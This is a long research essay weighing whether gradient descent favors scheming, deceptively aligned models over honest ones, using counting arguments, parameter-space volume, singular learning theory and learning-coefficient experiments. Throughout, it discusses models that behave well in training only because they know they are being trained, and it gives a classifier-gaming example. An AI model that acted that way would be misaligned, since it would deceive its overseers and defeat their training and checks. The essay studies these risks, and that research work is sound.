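Even if the extra reasoning takes few parameters, the benefit of many possible goals depends on how the slot stores them. For example, the slot might hold any one of a million interchangeable goals, or it might have ten parameters that can vary continuously without affecting behavior in training.

| What can vary | Gain with 10^6 examples | Effective parameters it pays for | Gain with 10^12 examples | Effective parameters it pays for |
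|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choice from a list of a million goals | 20 bits | 2 | 20 bits | 1 |
| Ten free parameters | 100 bits | 10 | 200 bits | 10 |

A list of goals works like copies of a solution in different places, so the volume it gains stays fixed as data accumulate. The gain from free parameters grows with the data in the same way as the loss from the extra reasoning. The ten free parameters offset that loss if the reasoning takes five effective parameters, but not if it takes 1,000. The list of goals doesn't offset it in either case.

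If the slot stores a goal's number on a list, it has no setting between goal 15 and goal 16, so the choice of goal is discrete. If the slot instead reads a direction in one of the network's layers, it can change gradually from "gold coins" to "hydrogen" through mixtures of the two. A model with a mixed goal also has a reason to behave well in training, so the freedom is continuous and could cover all 4,096 of the slot's weights in the earlier example.

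The deceptive model then doesn't have to specify how to point the slot at the intended goal. In that example, this leaves room for about ten effective parameters of extra reasoning if a pointer can be off by 80 degrees, and about 4,100 if it has to be almost exact. We also have to subtract a correction from this advantage, because some slot contents don't motivate the model to behave well. The correction is 1 bit if half of all contents motivate good behavior, and 10 bits if one in a thousand does.

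The less a model's goal affects its behavior in training, the more degenerate the model is, but the slot's content is completely free only if it never affects that behavior. A model whose goal is to get gold coins might sometimes go out of its way for a coin in a training maze. Suppose a slot parameter can range from −1 to 1, and moving it by *w* from its best value raises the loss by (0.01*w*)². At a tolerance of 10^−6, the parameter has to stay within 0.1 of its best value, and specifying it that precisely takes 3.3 bits. This is less than the 10 bits for an ordinary constrained parameter, but with enough data the slot parameter would count as fully constrained.

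### What to count

Belrose and Pope object to the counting argument because the same reasoning implies that networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned addition from 992 problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 training problems right. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly not learn to add, but in practice such networks do generalize.

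Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, even though by the same reasoning they should generalize worse, since a larger network can represent more of the bad functions. They attribute the wrong prediction to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to favor any. Its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For instance, every event has a probability of one half if the only options are that it happens or that it doesn't. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

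Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs or parameter settings, because many of these can compute the same function. He gave the example of data points that lie on a line. A great many programs produce that line, including the shortest one with any amount of useless text added, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and many ways to memorize the points. Counting this way favors simple functions, so the argument predicts generalization.

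We can check this with the addition example. A program that stores its answers in a table needs about 14.3 bits per answer. The answers to unseen problems can be anything, so they add no bits, but the 992 training answers have to be right, which takes about 14,200 bits. If a program that really adds needs 1,000 bits, it has an advantage over the table of more than 2^13,000 to 1.

By the same calculation, memorizing requires another 14.3 bits for every new training example. Scheming differs because a deceptive planner can work out the right answer to a new problem without those extra bits, just as an honest one can. Successful generalization is therefore strong evidence against memorization, but it doesn't help us tell an honest planner from a deceptive one.

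Belrose answered that program length is a poor model of neural networks, which have a fixed size and running time. She also said that the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than honest models is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that it would be best to count settings in the actual parameter space, but didn't think anyone understood that space well enough. By the end, they disagreed mainly about what to assume without a measurement.

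Wentworth also thought that a version of the counting argument based on compression or singular learning theory works. In that version, goal slots would appear for the same reason that large networks generalize. But he doubted, with low confidence, that an internal general-purpose search process saves space in current architectures. He expected most of the danger to come from different architectures in the future.

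*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show why it matters what we count. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we randomly choose its endpoints, 1/2 if we randomly choose its distance from the center, and 1/4 if we randomly choose its midpoint. The question has no single correct answer until we specify how to choose the line. Similarly, the share of possible AI systems with dangerous goals depends on whether we sample goals, programs or weights.

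Neural network training starts from a random draw of the weights with a known distribution, which settles part of this choice. Belrose considers this distribution the right measure, though she wouldn't call the result a counting argument, since it doesn't assume that all possibilities are equally likely. One commenter on the 2026 post expected that, among all possible weight settings of an enormous transformer, only a vanishingly small share of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The reply was that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution can produce legs without much difficulty. If volume matters, the relevant comparison is similarly restricted to settings that also do well on the training data.

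A later reviewer of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. A specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that names helpfulness as the goal, and it covers many goals because whatever fills the open slot becomes the goal.

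If he is right, we can't add the benefit of many goals to the benefit of a simple goal as if they were independent. Suppose the simplest suitable goal takes 10 bits to specify, and the number of suitable goals doubles with each additional bit. A goal that takes 11 bits gets half the weight of the simplest, but there are two of them, so each length contributes the same total. The first 20 lengths include about a million goals, which together have 20 times the weight of the simplest. Counting all of them adds only 4.3 bits to the simplest goal's weight, instead of the 20 bits they would add if they were all as simple.

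The reviewer also mentioned the CoinRun agents, which learned to collect the coin once researchers moved it in a small share of the training levels. Many other goals would have fit those levels too, but the agents learned the intended one. Byrnes didn't think this was much evidence about scheming, which is far beyond what those agents could do. Moving the coin exposes an agent that runs to the end of the level, but it wouldn't expose one that collects the coin because it knows it is in training. Byrnes accepted that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence if we could rule out this kind of scheming for other reasons.

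### Goals without a slot

A network may also have no separate part that stores a goal, in which case there would be no set of possible contents to count. Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that a goal is something inside an AI system that explains its behavior. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many heuristics for different situations and that a goal is a description people may use to summarize the resulting behavior.

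Belrose and Pope illustrate the difference with a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly all the small black dots in its surroundings are flies, natural selection can't distinguish between a frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots. A goal realist would say the frog must really aim at one or the other. They think evolution and training only need to produce the right behavior in situations that are likely to come up. A commenter objected that the likely situations are the ones in training, which may differ from later ones. An agent trained with red doors can still go wrong when the doors are blue, whether or not we say it has a goal.

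They also argue that a separate goal slot requires extra parameters. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible planner has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal requires it. A network that pursues only one goal could leave this information out and build the goal into its search process. The slot saves parameters only if the network uses it for many goals, such as the subproblems in Wentworth's account of planning. Wentworth replied that training a whole network on one task doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts, since evolution selected whole organisms and they ended up very modular.

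Even a network with an explicit objective might not pursue it in any general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several treatment plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. If most slot contents work like this, having many possible contents doesn't mean there are many possible schemers.

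When a network's aims are spread over its heuristics, the parameters that specify a goal are spread over them too. Suppose each of the maze network's 200 rules has 1,000 parameters and uses 10 of them to favor moves toward the exit. The goal then takes 2,000 parameters, compared with 50 in the slot from the break-even count. These 2,000 are already part of the rules' total, so they don't change the break-even count. But a second goal would require another 2,000, and no single pointer could reduce that number.

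Free parameters also have a different effect in such a network. Suppose that, outside the training mazes, each of the 200 rules could equally well lead toward any of four targets, and that the rules vary independently. All 200 would lead toward the same target in only about one in 10^120 cases. Most of the extra volume would belong to networks that behave incoherently in new mazes, and very little to networks that competently pursue an unintended goal. Rules that share a detector would go wrong together more often.

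Experiments on small agents have given mixed evidence about where goals are stored. Brown and Young's ten-variable model of agents' preferences fits both an agent that keeps ten numbers in a slot and one with many separate detectors whose combined effect follows the same formula. In 2023, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a preference for one color channel, which wouldn't need a slot because the first layer's weights could produce it by filtering out the other channels.

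Intervening on a network's internals can distinguish these possibilities better than observing its behavior can. If a goal slot exists, overwriting it should redirect the agent's whole plan, including steps it hasn't reached yet. If the goal is spread over many rules, changing one rule should affect only the situations where it applies. The agent in *Searching for Goals* was somewhere in between. Its reflexes could be partly redirected, but it had no apparent long-range plan.

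## Whether training favors solutions with more volume

The arguments for search and for heuristics both compare how much of parameter space each kind of solution fills. This comparison predicts what a network will learn only if gradient descent tends to end up in larger regions. A Bayesian learner favors larger regions by definition, but gradient descent starts at one point and follows the slope of the loss downhill, so we have to measure whether it favors them too.

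### Guessing parameters instead of training them

The idea that volume explains generalization is older than the dispute about search. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) claimed that a much larger share of starting points leads to good solutions than to bad ones. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) found that a small network trained on a spiral dataset had badly overfitted solutions, but that they filled too little of parameter space for training to be likely to reach them.

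The most direct test replaces gradient descent with random guessing. Researchers draw random parameter settings until one fits all the training data, so each solution's chance of selection is proportional to its volume. If guessed networks do as well on new data as trained ones, volume alone could explain why trained networks generalize. Chiang and colleagues reported roughly this result for small image classifiers in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023).

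*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes their result to the way standard architectures turn parameters into functions, which gives simple functions most of the volume. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* worked out an example for a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If its three parameters are drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, the probability is 13/48 that it outputs 1 for all inputs, but only 1/48 that it computes "both inputs are 1".

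Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the result of Chiang and colleagues' comparison depends on how the trained networks' starting weights are chosen. They collected 2,000 guessed and 2,000 trained networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. The guessed networks got 82.8% of new images right on average. The trained ones got 83.6% if their starting weights came from the range −1 to 1, as in the earlier work, but 96.3% with a standard initialization that adjusts the starting weights to the size of each layer.

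The larger starting weights produce such large outputs that the loss is tiny once all 16 images are classified correctly, and training nearly stops. Guessing isn't affected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher score. With proper initialization, training therefore had an advantage of 13.5 percentage points that volume can't explain.

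However, 16 images is a very small training set, and guessing takes far too long with larger ones. Pakman and colleagues got around this by using networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. The table shows how accurately one network, which had to recognize all ten digits, classified new images.

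| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. This could explain why Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets, found support for the volume hypothesis in 2026. But the advantage can grow if we measure it as a ratio of errors. With 30 training images, the random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. If gradient descent uses small batches of images, as it usually does in practice, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

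How well guessing generalizes also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that guessing becomes no better than chance as the network gets wider, but becomes perfect as it gets deeper, though the two results rest on somewhat different assumptions. Gradient descent generalized well throughout the paper's experiments.

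All of these experiments distinguish solutions by their accuracy on new data. A search process and a good set of heuristics could have the same accuracy, so we can't tell from these experiments which of the two training would find.

### Measuring volume around trained networks

Another approach is to compare the volumes of the basins that training reaches with those of basins it could have reached. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks fit the smallest training set of 600 images, so training on those images could in principle have produced any of them. Fan and colleagues estimated each basin's volume, using the loss on those 600 images, by moving the network's parameters in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the loss reached 0.1.

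The network trained on 600 images had a much larger basin than the other two, although it generalized worst. Training on 600 images never produced networks like the other two. Fan and colleagues found the same bias toward volume at every dataset size, for both digits and small photographs.

The volume hypothesis predicts this, but a network could also end up in a large basin simply because it stopped learning early. It stops once it fits its 600 images, and each further image would have constrained more of its parameters.

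The exceptions were modular arithmetic and a task with points arranged in a spiral, where training sometimes found smaller basins than the ones that came from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest there may be many small basins of the same type.

EleutherAI's results are also mixed. Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison by Huang and colleagues with an image classifier of 3.4 million parameters. The network trained with an added incentive to give wrong answers again ended up with less volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. However, it had more volume than the other network for much of training, and had less only after around 30,000 steps.

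In a later experiment on modular addition, EleutherAI compared two groups of networks with different activation functions. The groups had similar local volumes, but more of the networks in one group "grokked", meaning they suddenly began to generalize long after they had fit the training data. This is weak evidence against the volume hypothesis, because the hypothesis compares solutions within one parameter space, and networks with different activation functions map parameters to behavior differently.

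### Small weights and short descriptions

Vendrov instead thinks large networks generalize because of weight decay, which many training procedures use. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favors a small sum of squared weights, which is not the same as a short description. As evidence for his explanation, he cited work by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, in which weight decay slowly replaced memorized answers with a general algorithm.

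Bushnaq replied that the two pressures may nearly coincide. Weight decay penalizes strong connections, so it should reduce how much information parts of a network exchange. The network would then have fewer independent features and a broader basin. Bushnaq had not worked this out formally. Vendrov said he would consider it a crux if the two pressures turned out to be roughly equivalent.

A small example suggests that the answer depends on depth. Suppose a network has to pass on a value unchanged. It can use one chain of weights whose product is 1, or eight parallel chains whose products are each 1/8. The table gives the smallest possible sum of squared weights for each option.

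| Weights in each chain | One chain | Eight parallel chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

When each chain has one weight, weight decay favors the eight chains, although they take longer to describe. When each chain has three, it favors the single chain, as a preference for short descriptions would. Weight decay therefore matches that preference more closely for deep circuits than for shallow ones, and it may penalize shallow rules only lightly if they spread their computation over many small weights.

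Peleg and Hein's networks got 96.3% of new images right after training without weight decay, so generalization on that task didn't require it. But changing the size of the starting weights made a large difference to training and none to guessing, which fits Vendrov's broader point that training can favor some solutions for reasons unrelated to their volume.

### What compression reveals about free parameters

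Vendrov also objected that large models could be compressed only about twofold, and Bushnaq replied that free directions need not line up with single parameters. The volume argument depends on the difference in how many parameters two solutions leave free, so it doesn't require most parameters to be free. Suppose one solution constrains 90% of a network's billion parameters and another constrains 89%. Neither can be compressed much, but the second leaves ten million more parameters free. With a million training examples, that gives it an advantage of about 100 million bits.

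More recent evidence concerns the precision of weights instead of their number. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely, until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimated learning coefficients tolerated less rounding. Over a large part of training, a linear fit between the two explained 98% of the variation.

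They also give a rough formula for the number of bits that each parameter needs,

bits per parameter ≈ (λ/N) × log₂(1/ε),

where λ is the learning coefficient, N the number of parameters and ε the tolerance. At a tolerance of one in a million, a network with no free directions has λ = N/2 and needs about 10 bits per parameter. If half its directions are free, it needs about 5. It could then take up half as much memory without losing a single parameter.

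The formula is approximate because it compares the volume of a rounding cell with that of the basin without checking that the cell fits inside. For example, if the free directions lined up with individual weights, the other weights would still need 10 bits each. The experiment shows that compressibility changes with the learning coefficient, but it doesn't show what share of a model's parameters is free. So it supports using the learning coefficient to compare how compressible models are, but it doesn't replace Vendrov's twofold estimate with a new limit.

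Urdshals and colleagues also cite a 2021 result that illustrates Bushnaq's point about directions. Researchers fine-tuned a language model with 335 million parameters by adjusting only 200 numbers, and it reached about 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Each of those numbers can control a combination of many weights, so having only 200 relevant directions doesn't mean that the other weights can be deleted. (This result is about adapting a trained model to a new task, and it isn't clear how it relates to the number of free directions in the original model.)

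### Solutions that training can reach

Training can also favor a solution because it is easier to reach. If a series of small improvements leads to one solution, training may find it even if another has more volume. This is path dependence, meaning the result depends on the route training takes as well as on the available solutions.

Path dependence could favor heuristics. A rule that solves a tenth of the training mazes is useful even before the network has learned any others. A path search has to mark squares, spread outward from them and trace the route back, and may not produce a correct route until all three parts work.

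A simplified example shows how strong this effect might be. Suppose a search process has ten parts, each with a strength between 0 (missing) and 1 (fully working), and its contribution to the output is the product of the ten strengths. Ten rules contribute the average of their strengths. If every strength starts at 0.1, a small increase in one rule's strength improves the output by a tenth of that increase. The same increase in one part of the search improves the output by a billionth (0.1⁹) of that increase. The training signal is therefore 100 million times stronger for each rule than for each part of the search.

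The rules may then solve all the training mazes before the search has developed. At that point, the loss is close to zero and provides almost no signal for building the search, however large its basin is. In the break-even example, search had 10^420,000 times the volume of the rules. Even if training responded only to the thousandth root of that ratio, the odds would favor search by 10^420 to 1. But those odds apply only if training can reach both solutions.

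The example may exaggerate the problem, because search can develop gradually too. One round of spreading outward is enough for mazes where the exit is next to the start, and each additional round solves mazes with slightly longer paths. On the larger version of the path-following task, one looped network learned to follow up to six links but no more, so a partly developed procedure can be useful. Some parts of a search, such as a wall detector, could also develop before the rest because rules use them too.

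A network can also keep changing after it fits the data. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyzes gradient descent with added random noise. Among parameter settings with zero loss, the noise pulls the network toward more degenerate regions, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. A network that learned heuristics first could therefore drift toward search if search were more degenerate and a path of low loss connected the two. Without such a path, the network would have to cross a region of higher loss.

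The evidence on path dependence comes from other tasks. Peleg and Hein also started training from networks found by guessing that already fit the data. Almost all of them improved on new images, and their results did not differ significantly from those of ordinary training, so the starting solution hardly mattered. But when Brown and Young trained agents on two goals in succession, reversing the order could change the agents' later preferences considerably.

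To test this for search and heuristics, researchers could build a network of each kind by hand, with the same architecture and a perfect training score, and then continue training both with the usual noise. If the heuristic network turned into a search network and the search network remained one, that would be evidence that training favors search once search is within reach. If neither changed, the outcome of ordinary training would depend more on which solution it reached first.

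### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The free-energy formula gives the odds for a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings at once. Scherlis and Belrose use the term "strong volume hypothesis" for the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, and they think this claim is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which volume determines how often training ends in one basin instead of another, but not where within that basin it ends.

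They reject the strong version because gradient descent moves much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. Suppose the loss curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another. A Bayesian posterior would be 10 times as wide in the shallow direction. If many networks start with equal spread in both directions and follow the gradient without noise, the ratio of the shallow spread to the steep spread grows exponentially. By the time the shallow spread has shrunk by 10%, it is about 34,000 times the steep one.

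Noise can correct this only if it is equally strong in all directions. In practice, the noise from training on small batches is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper. If its variance is proportional to the curvature, the networks spread equally in both directions, so they are more concentrated in the shallow direction than they would be under a Bayesian posterior.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* lists conditions under which the two kinds of learning match: small training steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that varies slowly across parameter space. But *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that one well-known derivation of the match also requires the loss to be parabolic around its minimum. That requirement rules out the degenerate minima that singular learning theory is about.

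*Math for AI safety* offers singular learning theory's reply that Bayesian learning and gradient descent are closer than they appear. It cites Khan and Rue, who derive gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian rule. But approximations can lose information, so we would still need to know how well these preserve differences in volume.

Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that training favors solutions with more volume. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes experiments in which Mingard compared how likely training and random sampling were to find the same functions. The chances were roughly similar, but the tasks were small. Mingard also had to approximate random sampling, and Peleg and Hein object that the approximation requires infinitely wide networks.

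Small-batch gradient descent might favor volume more strongly than a Bayesian sampler does. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) found that it led to larger-volume minima than gradient descent with equal noise in all directions, which would sample from a posterior. The experiments covered only a simple image classifier and a linear network.

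*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes singular learning theory's account of how learning proceeds as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the account's link to gradient descent in systems such as transformers a conjecture.

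## Measured learning coefficients of general and specialized solutions

Researchers have estimated the learning coefficient λ in small networks that could solve a task either with one general method or with answers specialized to the training cases. For each experiment, we can check which solution had the lower λ and which one the network ended up with. The general methods here use one procedure for every case, which is the property that the argument for search relies on, though they don't search for plans.

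### Memorizing tasks or inferring them

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Liam Carroll and three colleagues trained small transformers to infer a hidden rule from examples. Each rule, or task, is a list of eight weights. The network receives eight numbers and has to predict their weighted sum plus random noise. To work out the weights, it can use up to 15 earlier examples from the same task, each with its inputs and output.

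Most of the networks trained on a fixed set of between 1 and 32,768 tasks, while one got a new task every time. There are two good ways to make the predictions. The general one is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples and works for any task. The specialized one is to memorize the training tasks, check how well each fits the examples, and average them, counting the tasks that fit best much more heavily. At the noise level in this experiment, a task whose squared errors add up to 1 more than another's counts about 1/55 as much.

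The specialized method makes the best possible predictions on any fixed set of training tasks, but it does worse on new tasks than ridge regression, the general method. As the number of training tasks grows, they cover the range of possible tasks more densely, so the two methods make increasingly similar predictions. A network therefore gives up less accuracy on the training tasks by using the general method.

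| Training tasks | Path during training | Final behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the specialized method | Specialized |
| 6 or 8 | Partway toward ridge regression, then away from it | Specialized |
| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge regression, then away from it | Specialized |
| 182 or 256 | Toward ridge regression, then partly away from it | In between |
| 362 or more | Straight to ridge regression | Ridge regression |

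Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for each network at the end of training. With very few tasks, the specialized networks had a lower λ than ridge regression, so they ended with the more degenerate solution. Their λ rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about 6 to 16 tasks, roughly the point where networks began to approach ridge regression before specializing. With more tasks than that, up to 128, the networks ended with the less degenerate solution.

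The proposed explanation is the trade-off between loss and λ in the free energy. With few tasks, the specialized method has both a lower loss and a lower λ. With an intermediate number, ridge regression has a lower λ but a higher loss, so it has the advantage only while there is little data. With many tasks, the difference in loss is so small that ridge regression still has the advantage when training ends.

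For example, if ridge regression's λ is lower by 20 and its loss is higher by 0.01, the specialized method has the lower free energy after about 20,000 examples. If the difference in λ grows to 100 and the difference in loss shrinks to 0.001, this happens after about 1.4 million examples. The experiment showed the same trend. The network trained on 16 tasks did best on new tasks after 2,570 training steps, and the one trained on 128 tasks did best after 14,700.

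The theory also predicts that the specialized method will eventually be favored for any fixed number of tasks, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression throughout training. The networks may have been too small to store so many tasks, or training may have been too short. They may also have become less able to change during training, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian trade-off. Carroll and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct, although smaller networks began to stay with ridge regression at slightly lower numbers of tasks, which suggests that network size has some effect.

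The comparison of λ also has gaps. No network trained on 16 to 128 tasks kept the ridge regression solution, so the comparison used the λ of the network trained on unlimited tasks instead. A ridge regression network might have a lower λ on a small set of tasks, because some of its parameters may matter only for other tasks. The sampler also hadn't fully converged for the networks trained on the fewest tasks.

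Above 32 tasks, the λ of the specialized networks stopped rising. Memorizing 128 tasks takes 1,024 numbers, four times as many as memorizing 32, so we would expect a higher λ. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly learned the specialized method.

They also estimated λ during training. In some networks it spiked around the time the network moved away from ridge regression, as the explanation predicts. With more tasks the spike was weak or absent, possibly because λ was falling in all the networks at that stage. They describe an earlier experiment in which λ fell similarly in a transformer trained on unlimited tasks. As λ fell, that transformer became worse at extremely rare tasks with large weights but stayed about as good at typical ones. This is what we would expect if parameters that matter only in rare situations can become free.

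### When both solutions fit the training data

The two solutions in Carroll and colleagues' experiment had different losses, so the experiment did not test whether the learning coefficient λ determines which of two equal-loss solutions is favored. Grokking comes closer to that case, because a network that groks fits its training data almost perfectly both before and after it begins to generalize.

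In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 52 and give the remainder after dividing by 53. For example, 30 + 40 = 70, which leaves 17. Training used 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each squaring its input.

The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs for a long time. Averaged over 100 random starts, λ rose to a peak during this period, then fell as accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed. The networks therefore ended with the general solution, which had a lower λ than the memorizing one. As with other estimates of λ, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

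They also derived formulas for λ, but these don't produce the same ranking. For a network of this size, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and about 80,900 for the general solution. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the weights going into the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones, while the general formula counts both. The general formula also assumes that all 1,024 units do something different. If only some do, it gives 79 for each of those units, so with 343 or fewer, the general solution's λ would fall below the top of the memorizing range.

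Among networks of different widths that all learned to generalize, the final λ rose in proportion to the number of hidden units. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network isn't simply a narrow one with spare units, because they would expect spare units to leave λ unchanged. This may not follow, because an idle unit has no effect only if its incoming weights or its 53 outgoing weights stay close to zero. By the simple count, keeping the outgoing weights there adds about 26.5 to λ, compared with 79 for a working unit. λ would therefore grow with width even if the extra units were idle, only less steeply.

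Both possibilities complicate the argument for compact solutions. If the general algorithm spreads over every unit, it leaves no part of the network free. If it uses only a few units, the need to keep the others from interfering still constrains some parameters. Bushnaq had the same difficulty with unused parameters when he tried to build short programs into transformers.

After accuracy leveled off, the learning coefficient λ kept falling while the sum of the loss's curvatures rose. The solution constrained fewer effective parameters, but on average the loss rose more steeply in the directions that were still constrained, so the solution's basin may not have grown.

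A lower λ also can't explain why the networks memorize first. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ should have the advantage from the start, apart from smaller terms in the free energy. The memorizing solution may be easier to reach. Training also used slight weight decay, so a preference for small weights could have contributed to the later switch.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on the same addition task, of which 168 grokked. The change in free energy was only weakly related to how long a network took to grok. Lakkapragada also mentions that the ranking was reversed on a different task, fitting sine curves, where a wide network that memorized had a lower λ than a small linear model built from sine and cosine waves. Most people would call the linear model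 the simpler solution, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the two models had different architectures.

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), an earlier hackathon project, also estimated λ for networks that do modular addition. A reader of the post couldn't tell from λ when the networks started to generalize. λ did begin to rise more sharply, but the reader thought the falling training loss could explain this.

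### From a fixed direction to the shortest path

An agent that learns from rewards has no right answers to match, so researchers need a replacement for the loss. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott and colleagues use regret, the best possible average reward minus the average reward the agent's policy earns. An idealized learner weights each parameter setting by e^(−nG), where G is its regret estimated from n episodes.

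The agent's policy affects which episodes the learner sees, so the learner has to weight each episode by the probability that the policy under evaluation would take the same actions, divided by the probability that the agent's policy would. If an episode consists of one move, which the agent made with a probability of 0.25 and the policy under evaluation would make with a probability of 0.5, the episode counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner doesn't need them.

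Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy near a suitable policy is again approximately nG + λ log n, where λ describes how fast the volume of nearby parameter settings shrinks as we allow less extra regret. The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best possible average from its starting position. This condition holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy.

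They tested the theory with the mouse and cheese from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, but in an 11 × 11 grid with no inner walls. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese was in the top left corner in about 40% of levels and in a random place in the rest. The reward shrank by 2% with each extra step. The table gives average estimates for 25 networks, which learned three policies in succession.

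| Policy | Mean λ | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| Random: moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 57 |
| Corner: heads for the top left corner, going through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 252 |
| Shortest path: goes directly to the cheese | 328.7 | 657 |

The networks kept each of the first two policies for a long time and then switched quickly. At each switch, regret dropped and λ jumped. Once a network had learned the shortest path, its λ gradually fell although its policy hardly changed, so training seems to have moved toward more degenerate versions of the same solution.

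The corner policy looks like a fixed rule with an exception for cheese on the way, while the shortest-path policy looks like general navigation, since it works for all 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions. A table with a separate move for each combination would need far more entries than the roughly 657 effective parameters, so the network probably reuses some of its computation.

But reuse doesn't imply search, because with no obstacles in the grid, the mouse only has to compare its position with the cheese's and step closer. A few hundred local rules might produce the same behavior, and Elliott and colleagues didn't look inside the networks to check.

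The most general policy had the highest λ here, unlike in the grokking experiment. Training still selected it because it earned more reward. A mouse that moves only up and left can't reach the cheese in about 42% of these levels, which makes its regret roughly 0.35 higher. Elliott and colleagues compare this to goal misgeneralization, because an agent whose training stopped early would head for the corner even though its designer wanted it to find the cheese.

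However, the free energy formula doesn't seem to explain when the policy changes. With the regret and λ above, a Bayesian learner would switch from the corner policy to the shortest path after about 5,000 episodes. The network that Elliott and colleagues show in detail was still following the corner policy after 2,000 training steps, which would be 20,000 episodes even with batches of ten. The shortest path may have been hard to reach from the corner policy.

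They also measured when networks switched from the random policy to the corner policy. The switch came later when the reward shrank more slowly with time. This fits the theory, because wasted moves then reduce the reward less, so the two policies differ less in regret. But the switch also came later when the cheese was more often away from the corner, although Elliott and colleagues had argued that this should favor the switch.

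### What the results imply for search

The regression experiment most closely parallels the break-even count, because the specialized solution's λ rose with the number of tasks until it exceeded the general solution's. Each task has eight weights, so the crossover at 6 to 16 tasks corresponds to 48 to 128 memorized numbers. If each number constrains one parameter, ridge regression needs only about 48 to 128 more effective parameters than the specialized method needs for everything besides the memorized numbers.

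We can't apply this crossover directly to search. A planner probably needs much more machinery than ridge regression, which would raise the number of tasks at which it becomes more degenerate than a collection of heuristics. But separate heuristics may need many more parameters per task than the specialized regression method, which would lower that number. The regression method uses one shared procedure to compare tasks with the examples, so each further task adds only eight numbers to a list, whereas a heuristic for recognizing a blue wall needs its own detector.

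The solution with the lower λ also didn't always win, since the specialized method beat ridge regression on 16 to 128 tasks by fitting the training data better. A collection of heuristics could have a similar advantage over search if it exploited small regularities in the training mazes that a general planner ignores.

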